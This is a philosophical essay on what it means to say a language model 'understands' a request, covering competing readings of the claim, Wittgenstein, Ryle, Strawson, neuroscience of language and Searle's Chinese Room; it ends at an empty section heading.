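# What it means to say that a language model "understands": literal and deflationary readings, and what the word commits a speaker to

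## What is in dispute when someone says that a model understood a request?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models, and people who use them often say that the assistant "understood" a question or an instruction. Such a statement is an *attribution* of understanding, meaning that it ascribes a mental property to the assistant. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether any of these attributions are true, and a good part of their disagreement is about what the word means. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that the field "remains deeply divided" on whether a model can understand what it reads and writes.

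A user tells an assistant with access to their calendar and email, "Move my meeting with Dana to after lunch and tell her why." The assistant finds the meeting, moves it to 1:30 and writes Dana an appropriate note. The user says, "It understood me."

The request gives no date or hour, and the assistant has to take "her" to mean Dana. The request also doesn't state the reason for the move, so the assistant has to get it from the calendar or from something the user wrote earlier. People would readily say that a human secretary who filled these gaps correctly had understood the request. They hesitate to say the same of the assistant, even when they agree on everything that happened.

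### From a network to an assistant

The assistant's core is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns an estimated probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of "The cat sat on the", after which a model assigns some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". To compute these probabilities, the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the vector for "her" in the user's request can carry information about Dana. Another operation revises each vector separately. The network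 computes the probabilities from the last vector in the sequence.

To produce text, a small program that runs the network picks one token, usually at random and weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again on the result. Repeating these steps produces Dana's note one token at a time.

The weights come from training. Developers first have the network predict the next token across a very large body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the token that came next a higher probability. The resulting network is good at continuing documents but not very useful to talk to, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers by people or other AI systems. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing this later training as a removable filter, since it changes the same weights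 that hold what the network learned earlier. After training the weights stay fixed, so if the assistant "remembers" that the user has a dentist's appointment at eleven, the product has stored the text and put it back into the input.

A network that returns probabilities cannot search or change a calendar by itself, so developers wrap it in software that supplies standing instructions, keeps the conversation and offers tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the model produces a structured request, ordinary code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. In the meeting example, the network first produces a request for a calendar search. Code runs the search and adds the results to the input. The network then produces a request to change the start time, and later the note and a request to send it. The surrounding software can greatly affect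 what the whole system achieves. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gives a language model access to genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

### Which "it"?

When a user says that "it" understood, "it" could refer to several things, including the network. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a "large language model" is, strictly, only the function from tokens to probabilities, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, although people also use the term for the whole product. He finds it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs, and thinks the word "belief" becomes more fitting as engineers add conversation, vision, tools and perhaps a body. His argument seems to carry over from belief to understanding a request, though not perfectly.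 We expect someone who understood a request to be able to act on it, but a person can also understand a request and do nothing.

The running system is another candidate, but it is hard to say what that is. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the hardware that runs the model from the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. The hardware is a poor candidate because providers route successive steps of one conversation to different data centres, so the calendar search might run in Virginia and Dana's note in Texas. A single chip may also serve many conversations at once. A product may even switch models halfway through a conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the thing we talk to with a virtual entity tied to the thread of the conversation, and a thread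 can survive such a switch.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that successive steps of a conversation share little more than a transcript, which is too weak a connection to make them one lasting subject. They reply that attention carries over far more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction that follows the 101st token draws on about 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each with a signal of 128 numbers. Birch could respond that any copy of the same network could recompute those signals from the transcript.

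A speaker might also mean that a character understood the request. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that users interact with "the Assistant", which they describe as roughly like a character in a story that the model generates. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) similarly describes the later stages of training as producing a model that is good at predicting what this character would say. Such a character could understand a request only if it exists. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, argue that it does exist, as a real pattern in the exchange between user and model, which would mean that the user helped to produce it. They also argue that people need to attribute mental states to the character to predict how the conversation will go.

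Most people who say "It understood me" have surely not chosen among these. People who don't believe in machine minds face the choice too, because, as Beckmann and Butlin note, someone who treats mental attributions as a useful fiction still needs to know which entity the fiction is about.

### Five ways to take the sentence

Even if "it" refers to the running assistant, the user could mean quite different things. On a *literal* reading, the user means "understand" in an established sense, and the sentence is true or false in that sense. Literal readings vary in how much they require of the assistant. There are also three familiar ways of speaking non-literally.

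| Reading | What the user means by "It understood me" | What would show the user to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding literal | "It grasped what I meant, with whatever weighty thing that takes, such as consciousness or contact with the world." | The assistant lacks the weighty thing, however well it handled the meeting. |
| Undemanding literal | "It had the abilities or inner workings that are enough for understanding a request like mine." | The assistant got there by luck, or by a shortcut that fails when the wording changes. |
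| Metaphorical | "It was like dealing with someone who understood me." | The likeness is poor. |
| Make-believe | "In the pretence that there is a helper at the other end, the helper understood me." | The pretence does not go that way: the helper moved the wrong meeting. |
| Shorthand | "It turned my sentence into the right calendar change and a suitable message." | The change or the message was wrong. |

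People who favour a demanding reading disagree about what understanding requires. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) sets out a definition that requires both accurate performance and subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. Others require *grounding*, whatever connects words to the things they are about. *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats Stevan Harnad's 1990 comparison between a system whose symbols lead only to other symbols and a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A robot could perhaps have grounding without experience. Still others require communicative intentions, so the assistant would have to mean something by its note to Dana.

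The undemanding and shorthand readings are easy to confuse because the same facts about the calendar bear on both. They differ in how a user would respond to a proposal to drop the word "understood" and describe only the calendar changes. A user who meant the word as shorthand would lose only brevity. Shanahan similarly notes that "ChatGPT knows you're a computer scientist" is easier to say than a sentence about weights and strings of text. He is discussing "knows" and "thinks", but "understood" is just as convenient. A user with the undemanding reading would object that the assistant really did understand, in a sense that also fits people, and that the description leaves this out.

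A metaphor makes a comparison, whereas make-believe requires the speaker to take part in a pretence, as when children agree that tree stumps are bears. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, develops an account based on make-believe. Asking users which of these they meant may not help. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) calls an attribution "unironic" if the speaker would sincerely stand by it on reflection and "ironic" if the speaker does not intend it literally, but acknowledges that many users may be unsure which kind they are making.

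### Meaning, truth and evidence

Arguments over the user's remark mix up three questions: what the sentence means, whether it is true, and how anyone could tell. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), Keeling and Street draw the same distinction for a model's degrees of confidence. Two colleagues could go through the complete log of what the assistant did, agree on every line, and still disagree about whether it understood the request.

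The two colleagues may mean different things by "understand", one a reliable ability and the other a conscious grasp, in which case more log entries will not settle the dispute. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that disputes about whether current systems understand are often of this sort, driven less by evidence than by assumptions about what understanding requires. But the colleagues may also agree on the meaning and differ about the facts. If both think that understanding a request requires an ability that survives a change of wording, they can test the model with "Can Dana and I talk once I've eaten? Let her know the reason", or add a second Dana to the address book. If they agree instead that understanding requires experience, they may find that neither of them knows how to test for it.

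What counts as evidence that a model understood a request depends on what the user means by "understood". If the assistant responds correctly to a hundred rewordings of the request, that is good evidence that it has a robust ability, but almost no evidence that it has experiences, unless someone supplies a theory that links the two. So it seems sensible to ask what the user meant before asking for tests.

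Whether a user should say that a model understood a request is a separate question from whether the claim is true. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* draws this distinction and describes a view on which attributions of mental states to models are literally false but acceptable as a tool for interpreting what the models do.

### Two uses of "deflationary"

Writers on this subject use "deflationary", confusingly, for two different positions. One is the denial that models understand. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, call people "deflationists" if they want to drop cognitive words for models and speak of matrix multiplication or pattern-matching instead. Lin applies "deflationary" to slogans such as "just autocomplete", and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, define deflationism as the denial that any attributions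 of mentality to models are accurate or appropriate.

The other move is to lower the requirements for understanding without changing one's view of the machine. This is deflationary in the sense philosophers use when they discuss truth. A deflationist about truth can accept that some claims are true, but thinks that being true involves less than one might have supposed.

Suppose the user explains, "It understood me, and by that I mean only that it could work out what I wanted and act on it." This claim is literal and may well be true. It is also deflationary in the sense that it asks little of the model, so a reading can be both literal and deflationary. A deflationist in the other sense, someone who denies that the model understands, would reject the claim. In the broad sense of the term, a reading is deflationary if it credits the model with less than a mind like ours. This includes the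 metaphorical, make-believe and shorthand readings as well as the undemanding literal one. Philosophers already have another name, *error theory*, for the view that people mean a class of statements literally and that the statements are false.

### Why the choice of reading matters

For users, the practical issue is trust. Someone who thinks the assistant understood the request about Dana is more likely to let it handle the whole week's schedule. Queloz and Beckmann argue that people cannot decide how far to trust a model's output without some view of what it has understood. They contrast this view with that of "indifferentists", who care only whether the outputs are good. The indifferentist has a point about the meeting, because the user can simply check the calendar. Queloz and Beckmann's own example is a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case. She cannot check the diagnosis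 at a glance, and she cannot tell from a high benchmark score whether this unusual patient resembles the cases in the benchmark. She needs to know whether the model tracks how the disease works or merely reproduces medical language. That is a question about understanding in an undemanding sense, and learning that the model was conscious would not help her answer it.

Researchers have to say what they tested. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 on its own beat a control group of physicians by 16 percentage points on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians with access to GPT-4 beat the control group by only 2, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a later trial with a redesigned workflow, clinicians reached 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. A report that "the model understands diagnosis" would not distinguish between the network, the product and the way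 people worked with it. Some researchers also have moral questions in mind. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether beliefs and desires apply to models literally or as "an elaborate metaphor", partly because desires bear on whether something can be harmed. That reason does not transfer directly to "understands", since a system could understand a request, on a modest reading, without having any desires.

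People who write about AI often face this choice. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites an editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* that recommends editing anthropomorphic language out of publications. It also cites AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's warning that picturing a model as a mind shapes how people use these systems and how they write and apply laws to them. Flat denials also have effects. Lin criticises the AI policies of SAGE, an academic publisher, and the Association for Psychological Science for stating that models cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking". He thinks this builds a strong claim about cognition into a rule for authors, and that the publishers could instead have named the tasks that worried them and asked how reliably a given system performs them.

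## How do we use "understand" of people, and what does that use require?

We use "understand" of people in different ways. "Dana understands Portuguese" means that she has a lasting ability, which extends to sentences she has never heard. "Dana understood the message" is about one message on one occasion. A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. A fluent speaker can fail to understand "Put it in the usual place" because she doesn't know what "it" is, and a tourist who knows no Portuguese can understand a waiter who points at a chair.

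Someone who understands tax law can work out a case the textbook doesn't cover. Someone who understands why the boiler failed has the explanation, not just the plumber's words for it. Understanding one's sister is different, and is probably some mixture of predicting her, knowing what matters to her and sympathising with her.

"I understand that you are leaving" is a hedge. The speaker has heard that you are leaving but doesn't want to vouch for it, so he can add "but perhaps I have that wrong", which would sound odd after "I know that you are leaving". The hedge mostly disappears in the third person, where "She understands that you are leaving" normally implies that you are.

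When a user says that an assistant understood a request, the closest human use is the one about a single message.

### A state, a success and a matter of degree

In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein places "understand" close to "can" and "is able to", all of which can describe a person who is asleep. You can answer "What are you doing?" with "I'm reading your email", but not with "I'm understanding your email". Wittgenstein gives similar examples. A man can have understood a word since yesterday, but it would be strange to ask whether he has understood it continuously, as he might have been in pain continuously. Wittgenstein also asks when someone knows how to play chess: all day, or only during a move? And do they know the whole of chess during each move?

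"Understand" is also a success word. "She understood what he wanted, but she was wrong about what he wanted" contradicts itself. To report a mistaken interpretation we need extra words, as in "She understood him to mean Thursday". People can therefore wrongly believe they understand something, like Wittgenstein's speaker who thought he knew what "relative" and "absolute" motion meant and then found that he didn't.

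Understanding also comes in degrees. A secretary might understand that a meeting has to move without seeing why anyone needs to hear the reason.

### What people go by

Suppose the user in the earlier example sends the request about Dana to a human secretary. We judge whether he understood it by what he does, without inspecting his brain. He moves the right meeting to a time after lunch and gives Dana the real reason. If we ask him what the user wanted, he can say so in his own words. If the calendar holds two meetings with Dana, he asks which one. If the user writes "after lunch, so 11:30", he questions the time.

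A secretary doesn't have to do all of this to have understood. He may have understood perfectly even if he goes home ill before touching the calendar. But people no longer say he understood if they learn that he moves every meeting to 1:30 whatever anyone asks, or if he gets confused when the user says "my one o'clock with Raj" instead.

Now suppose the secretary moves the right meeting, which is with Dana Ortiz in accounts, but sends the note to Dana Webb in sales. Whether he understood depends on how that happened. If he clicked on the wrong name in a list, he understood the request but made a slip in carrying it out, and he would say "Ortiz" if asked who the note was for. If he believed the meeting was with Webb, he understood the English but misunderstood whom the user meant. If he wrote to the first Dana in the address book without thinking about who was in the meeting, people would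 say he hadn't understood the request, and they might begin to doubt whether he understood the calendar change he got right.

The user can ask most of the same questions about an AI assistant that writes to the wrong Dana. If the log shows that it looked up who was attending, drafted a note to Ortiz and then filled in Webb's address, the mistake looks like a slip. If it never looked up who was attending, the mistake looks more like the third case. So even someone who thinks real understanding takes more than passing the everyday tests can use them to tell a machine's better performances from its worse ones.

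### Wittgenstein's pupil

In his best-known discussion of the word "understand", Wittgenstein attacks the natural idea that all these performances are only signs, and that the understanding itself goes on in the secretary's mind while he reads the message.

He starts with someone who hears the word "cube" and understands it at once. The use of the word stretches over years, so what could she have grasped in that moment? Even if a picture of a cube came to mind, it wouldn't settle how to use the word, because with a suitable method of projection the same picture also fits a triangular prism. A second picture showing the method of projection doesn't help, because people could apply that in different ways too. Two people could have the same thing in mind and go on to use the word differently, and then we wouldn't say that it meant the same to both.

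Wittgenstein's next example is a pupil who is learning to write out the numbers. He copies the first few and at some point continues correctly by himself. He has to get it right often before anyone says that he has mastered the system, but no particular number of correct steps is enough. An objector replies that the pupil is only applying his understanding when he continues the series, and that the understanding itself is a state from which the correct steps come. Wittgenstein suspects that the objector is thinking of an algebraic formula from which the series follows. But people can apply a formula in more than one way, just as they can a picture, so what the pupil does with it remains a criterion of whether he understands.

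Later the teacher gives the same pupil the order "add 2" and checks his work up to 1000. Beyond that the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. He naturally took the order as we would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". The teacher had not learned this from a hundred correct answers, and it is hard to think of anything in the pupil's mind during the lessons that would have ruled out this reading.

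Wittgenstein advises us to "try not to think of understanding as a 'mental process' at all". Sudden understanding looks like the hardest case for this view, because "Now I can go on!" seems to report an event. He imagines one person writing 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches. The watcher might try formulas until he finds *n*² + *n* − 1, notice that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognise the series, have a feeling of "that's easy", or say nothing and simply carry on. None of these happens every time. Nor is the formula enough, since it could occur to someone who didn't understand it. Even if a hidden process were found in every case, Wittgenstein asks why that process should *be* the understanding, and how it could have been hidden from a man who said he understood because he did.

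Wittgenstein's own account appeals to the circumstances in which the watcher speaks. Because he has learned algebra and used such formulas before, he may say "Now I can go on" when the formula occurs to him. Wittgenstein compares the remark to a signal, which others judge by what the man does next. If he then gets stuck, we might say that he was wrong, or that he could go on a moment ago and now can't. Wittgenstein thinks we say different things in different cases, and the example of the secretary with two Danas seems to support him.

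The argument is strong against the view that understanding is a picture, a formula or a feeling, but weaker against the view that it is a lasting brain state that gives the pupil his ability. Wittgenstein considers this second view and objects that such a state ought to have a second criterion, a knowledge of how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. A neuroscientist could answer that she hopes to supply that knowledge. She might succeed, and so explain how pupils come to understand. But if her scans conflicted with the pupil's written exercises year after year, teachers would surely judge his understanding by the exercises.

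Wittgenstein's nearby example of reading aloud, which leaves aside whether the reader understands the text, suggests that machines may be different here. A beginner who is being taught to read gets a word right by accident, and later he reads reliably. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word was the first he really read, unless someone lays down a definition. But with a device that turns marks into sounds as a pianola does, we could say that it began to read when someone connected certain wires. The point about the beginner applies easily to understanding, since a trainee secretary has no first request that he really understood. The point about the device suggests that people could choose to decide whether a machine understands by how it is built, which is not how they learned to apply the word to each other.

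### Ryle's dispositions

Gilbert Ryle reached a similar position by asking how we manage to talk about other people's minds. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacks a doctrine, which he traces to Descartes, that words such as "know" and "intend" name episodes in a private stream of consciousness. If so, only the person having those episodes could check whether such a word applied. Yet teachers, magistrates, employers and non-commissioned officers judge every day whether these words apply to other people, and know how to correct their mistakes. Ryle concludes that the words don't work as the doctrine requires. He describes a visitor who tours the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks to see the University. He would probably say that someone who watches the secretary deal intelligently with the request, and then asks where the understanding took place, makes the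 same mistake.

Ryle held that many mental words are dispositional, meaning that they describe a tendency or ability to do certain things in certain conditions, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* illustrates the account with "Jones believes the earth is round". An open-ended list of things that Jones might infer, imagine, say or do would satisfy this sentence. Ryle called a scientific law an "inference ticket" because it lets its holder infer one fact from another, and he thought dispositional sentences do this too.

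Jones's case concerns belief. If we treat "The secretary understood the request" the same way, the list might include moving the meeting, answering "Which Dana?", and noticing that lunch now runs until two. The account seems to hold despite two differences. This ticket covers a single request and may expire within the hour. And because "understand" is a success word, the ticket lets us expect that the secretary will mostly get things right, whereas Jones's beliefs may be false.

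As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, Ryle needed only the fact that people have workable ways to defend and challenge what they say about each other's minds. Many philosophers have taken him for a behaviourist who wanted to translate mental words into statements about behaviour. That translation, which his account doesn't require, would fail because the list of statements would never end and a change in circumstances could make any of them false. For example, a secretary who understood perfectly might do nothing out of resentment, and "resentment" is another mental word.

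He also argued against putting a hidden act of thought behind every intelligent performance. If acting intelligently always required consulting the rules first, a person could do that consulting intelligently or stupidly, so doing it intelligently would require another consultation before it, and so on without end. People also reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning.

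Later philosophers such as David Armstrong, Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor kept Ryle's link between mind and behaviour but treated mental states as inner causes, because they thought his version explained nothing. *What you know when you know how someone behaves* calls this ironic, because Ryle had already rejected something close to their view in his book's "Understanding and Misunderstanding" section. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends his objection to computations, arguing that if hidden computations made it true that someone understood, our everyday skill with the word "understand" would be a mystery. That seems too strong, since people could tell who had measles long before anyone had identified the virus.

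### What it is like to understand

Neither Wittgenstein nor Ryle gives the experience of understanding much of a role. Galen Strawson thinks that experience is obvious to anyone who attends to it. In *Real Intentionality v.2* (2005), he asks the reader to compare hearing "I'm reading War and Peace" with hearing "barath abalori trafalon". Both are experiences of sound, but the first also includes what he calls "understanding-experience". An earlier version of the argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* presents it, compares Jack, who speaks no French, with Jacques, a native speaker. Both hear someone say "La vie est belle", but what it is like to hear it differs between them.

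Sceptics accept the difference but deny that explaining it requires a special kind of experience. Speech sounds different to people who know the language, partly because they attend differently to its sounds and rhythm, so Jacques may just be having a different auditory experience. This reply works less well for "I am going to the bank", which someone can hear as being about money or about a river while the sounds stay the same. A sceptic can suggest that mental images or feelings make the difference, or deny that there is one. After that, the two sides mostly give conflicting reports of what they find when they look inward. One suggestion is that people differ in this respect. Dodd, in *Meaningful Experiences* (2012), defends the reality of experiences of understanding, but he starts by asking only whether some people sometimes have them.

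Suppose Strawson is right that these experiences are common. Jacques has both the language and the experience, and Jack has neither, so comparing them can't show whether Jacques needs the experience to understand. To find out, we would want someone who has one without the other.

People can have the experience of understanding without understanding. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, give the example "More people have been to Russia than I have." The sentence means nothing, but many readers will feel that they have understood it until they try to say what it means. Wittgenstein describes a man who is certain that he has remembered a tune, but who starts to sing it and gets stuck. Strawson himself holds that experience isn't sufficient for thinking about a particular thing. He imagines that Lucy is thinking about a real moose called Mandy,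 while a freak disturbance in Louis's brain gives him an experience exactly like hers. Louis's thought isn't about Mandy, because he has never had any contact with her.

Examples of understanding without the experience are harder to find. A secretary might deal with the request automatically, while thinking about his holiday, and be able to explain afterwards what he did and why. Most people would say that he understood the request. But he is a conscious person and may have had a faint experience that he doesn't recall, so a defender of Strawson can resist the example. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Strawson concedes that our ability to interpret speech seems to rest on processes that involve no experience. But he defines a mental being as one that can have experiences, and attributes mental properties only to such beings. If understanding is a mental property, a machine that can't have experiences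 lacks it by definition. He says there that he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument".

Understanding a request about Dana presumably involves thinking about Dana, and Strawson argues in the 2005 paper that without experience no state is about one thing rather than another. Suppose a robot with no experience collects purple pyramids. One of its internal states is caused by the pyramids, but also by the signals that reach its control system and by whatever happened 50 milliseconds before that. The robot's behaviour doesn't determine which of these causes the state is about, so if the state is about anything, it is about all of them. A person's thought is about the pyramid alone because the person *takes* it to be about the pyramid, and taking it that way is part of the experience.

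Other philosophers would pick out the right cause by what the state evolved to do, by how the robot learned, or by what would count as an error. Strawson replies that some of these tests include far too much, such as states of single cells, and that others exclude an exact duplicate of a thinker that came about by accident. He allows only one alternative to his view, which he attributes to Daniel Dennett, namely that nothing is really about anything and we merely find it useful to talk as if some things were. Anyone who thinks there is a position between these two will not accept that experience is necessary. The contrast between Jack and Jacques makes it plausible that understanding usually comes with an experience, but the claim that it must do so depends on Strawson's argument, which is much more contested.

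### Shallow and deep understanding

Casto and colleagues propose an account of what greater understanding consists of in the human brain. A network of regions, mainly in the left temporal and frontal lobes, responds when people read, speak or listen to speech, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. On their proposal, this language network gives a person only *shallow* understanding. It recognises words, combines them and forms an abstract representation of the sentence, using only knowledge of how people use language. *Deep* understanding means building a mental model of the people, objects and places that the sentence describes. To do that, the brain must send information from the language network to other regions, a step they call exportation.

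They support the first half with two findings. The language regions respond about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, so they don't seem to check sentences against knowledge of the world. Even severe damage to these regions can leave a person's grasp of concepts intact.

The best evidence for exportation concerns thoughts about other minds. The right temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responds strongly when people read a story that depends on what a character believes, but not when they read a logically similar story about a physical representation, such as an outdated photograph. It also responds when readers only need to follow the text, without answering a question. The evidence is weaker for physical reasoning and for places, and some studies of other regions found no exportation.

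Under this proposal, the secretary's language network could connect "her" with "Dana", but he would need the brain regions for thinking about minds to work out what Dana would want to know. He could probably get through much of his office conversation on shallow understanding alone. Casto and colleagues think it may be enough for exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist or half-listening to a spouse. They also expect that someone listening to a doctor explain a treatment is more likely to process the explanation deeply after being diagnosed than before.

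They say that activity in the further regions doesn't prove that someone understood deeply, since a person can try to picture a scene and fail. They also say that researchers have no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour. Without such a measure, nobody can check whether people who export more understand more. Wittgenstein's question about the hidden process, how one would know what to look for, applies here too. The proposal may well be a good account of what the brain does when people understand, but it still depends on some independent way to tell when they do.

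### One word, one thing?

In "I understand that you are leaving", "understand" works as a hedge, which is a separate sense of the word, or close to it. "I understand tax law and that you are leaving" sounds like a joke. The other uses are harder to separate. "She understands the request and why he made it" is ordinary, though the first half concerns a message and the second an explanation. People also grade and qualify the word in much the same way across these other uses. They do something similar for machines. For example, Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that image-recognition systems appear to have "some understanding" of objects.

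Most uses of "understand" seem to involve some ability to get things right, but the ability differs from one use to the next, and the uses need not all share a single ingredient. Someone can understand a request without understanding the person who made it, and an expert on a subject may be very bad at following instructions. Wittgenstein thought that the criteria for "understand" were more complicated than they look and that definitions usually fail to resolve the puzzles about it. One of these uses also includes both shallow and deep understanding, and a listener can have only the shallow kind.

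The various tests for whether a person understands a request usually agree. Someone who acts fittingly can normally also paraphrase the request, spot an ambiguity and say whom she had in mind, and she is conscious as well. People can therefore learn the word without deciding which of these it depends on. Wittgenstein remarks that the use of a word is clear only in normal cases, and that the more abnormal the case, the more doubtful it becomes what we should say. He adds that weighing cheese to set its price would lose its point if the lumps often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. An AI assistant that paraphrases a request flawlessly but may have no experience is an abnormal case, so the habits people formed with secretaries don't settle what to say about it.

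## Is it a metaphor when we say it of a machine?

People described machines as knowing, perceiving and understanding things long before there were chatbots. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) gives the examples of a door that "knows when to open" because of its photoelectric cell, a thermostat that perceives changes in temperature, and an adding machine that understands how to add and subtract but not how to divide. He regards these descriptions as metaphors. Searle says that he understands English, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all, but that his car and his adding machine understand nothing.

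Searle thinks it comes naturally to us to describe our tools as if they had purposes because they are extensions of our own purposes. He doesn't object to the habit, but holds that "no philosophical ice is cut" by it. When critics pointed out that understanding comes in degrees, he agreed, but said that a programmed computer has zero understanding. He also sets aside the fact that "understand" is a success word, because he is asking whether the machine has any state of mind that could succeed or fail.

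The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can have beliefs. Searle thought that any theory with this result was false and would leave nothing to distinguish minds from livers. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replies that we should ascribe beliefs only where doing so best expresses what we know about a system, which excludes light switches but sometimes includes thermostats. If you tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child knows what to expect. McCarthy compares the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system although nobody would need a number system just for them.

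His example is about belief, but "It doesn't understand that it's only a candle" would help the child just as much. A good metaphor would help the child too, so the fact that "understand" is useful here doesn't show that it is literal.

Searle later drew a finer distinction, which Jafarov (2019) explains in *Intentionality and Perception* using three of Searle's sentences about thirst. The distinction concerns *intentionality*, the philosophers' term for being about something. When Searle says that he is thirsty, he is speaking literally and reporting a desire to drink. The intentionality of that desire is *intrinsic*, because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. When he says that his lawn is thirsty, he is using a metaphor for its capacity to absorb water. The lawn has only *as-if* intentionality, which means it has none. When he says that the French words "j'ai grand soif" mean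 "I am very thirsty", he is again speaking literally, but the words' intentionality is *derived*, because they mean this only through French speakers' use of them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle holds that all meaning in language derives from the intrinsic intentionality of minds.

On this scheme, the assistant's note to Dana literally means that the meeting has moved, because English speakers have given its words that meaning. But "The assistant understood why Dana needed a reason" is figurative, like the remark about the lawn. So Searle can accept that a machine produces meaningful sentences and still deny that it understands them.

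### The Chinese Room

Searle was objecting to literal claims about computers, and would not have argued with researchers who said "understand" of them as he said it of doors. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had claimed that computers have exactly the kind of cognition people have, and some admirers of Roger Schank's programs at Yale held that the programs literally understood stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could also answer such questions, because they contained a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants.

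To test the claim, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by their shapes, and then a third, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response. He doesn't know that they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, his rules a program and the symbols he returns answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that his answers look like a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and doesn't understand the Chinese ones at all.

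The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning in three steps, roughly as follows:

1. If a program could be enough for understanding Chinese, there would be some program that made anything running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So no program is enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle denies only that something could literally understand just by running a program. He thinks machines can understand, because he thinks human beings are machines. He also allows that an artificial machine might understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and that Martians might have minds made of different stuff.

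### The process in the man's head

Before publishing, Searle gave a talk about the room at Berkeley, where he met what people now call the *systems reply*. Its defenders accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say that the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is now just a part of him.

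McCarthy accepts Searle's story but not his conclusion. He gives the name Mr. Hyde to the man and Dr. Jekyll to the process the man carries out in his head. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy argues that Jekyll does if he meets "certain other conditions for understanding", which McCarthy doesn't list. Hyde produces Jekyll by following the program that specifies him, whereas in Stevenson's novel the two seem to take turns with one body.

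Something inside a man might understand what the man doesn't. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve the equations that let us catch a ball, though most of us couldn't solve them if asked. David Cole adds some questions that Searle's story leaves out. If someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be about Searle's height or breakfast. If the same program also answers in Korean, with different memories and a denial that it knows any Chinese, the two sets of answers can't both express one person's beliefs.

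Searle had already considered the suggestion that the man in the Chinese room contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He says the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also thinks the only reason to believe that a subsystem understands Chinese is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. If they were, he says, we would have to credit his stomach with understanding, since it also processes information at some level of description.

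The comparison with the stomach is weak, because a stomach can't hold a conversation. But Searle is right that McCarthy hasn't shown that Jekyll understands. McCarthy has shown that Hyde's ignorance is poor evidence that Jekyll doesn't understand. Without that evidence, the second of the three steps establishes only that the man doesn't understand. In an AI assistant, the chips that do the arithmetic correspond to Hyde. Jekyll could be whatever "it" might refer to when a user says "It understood me", such as the running instance or the character.

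### Does a trained network fit in the room?

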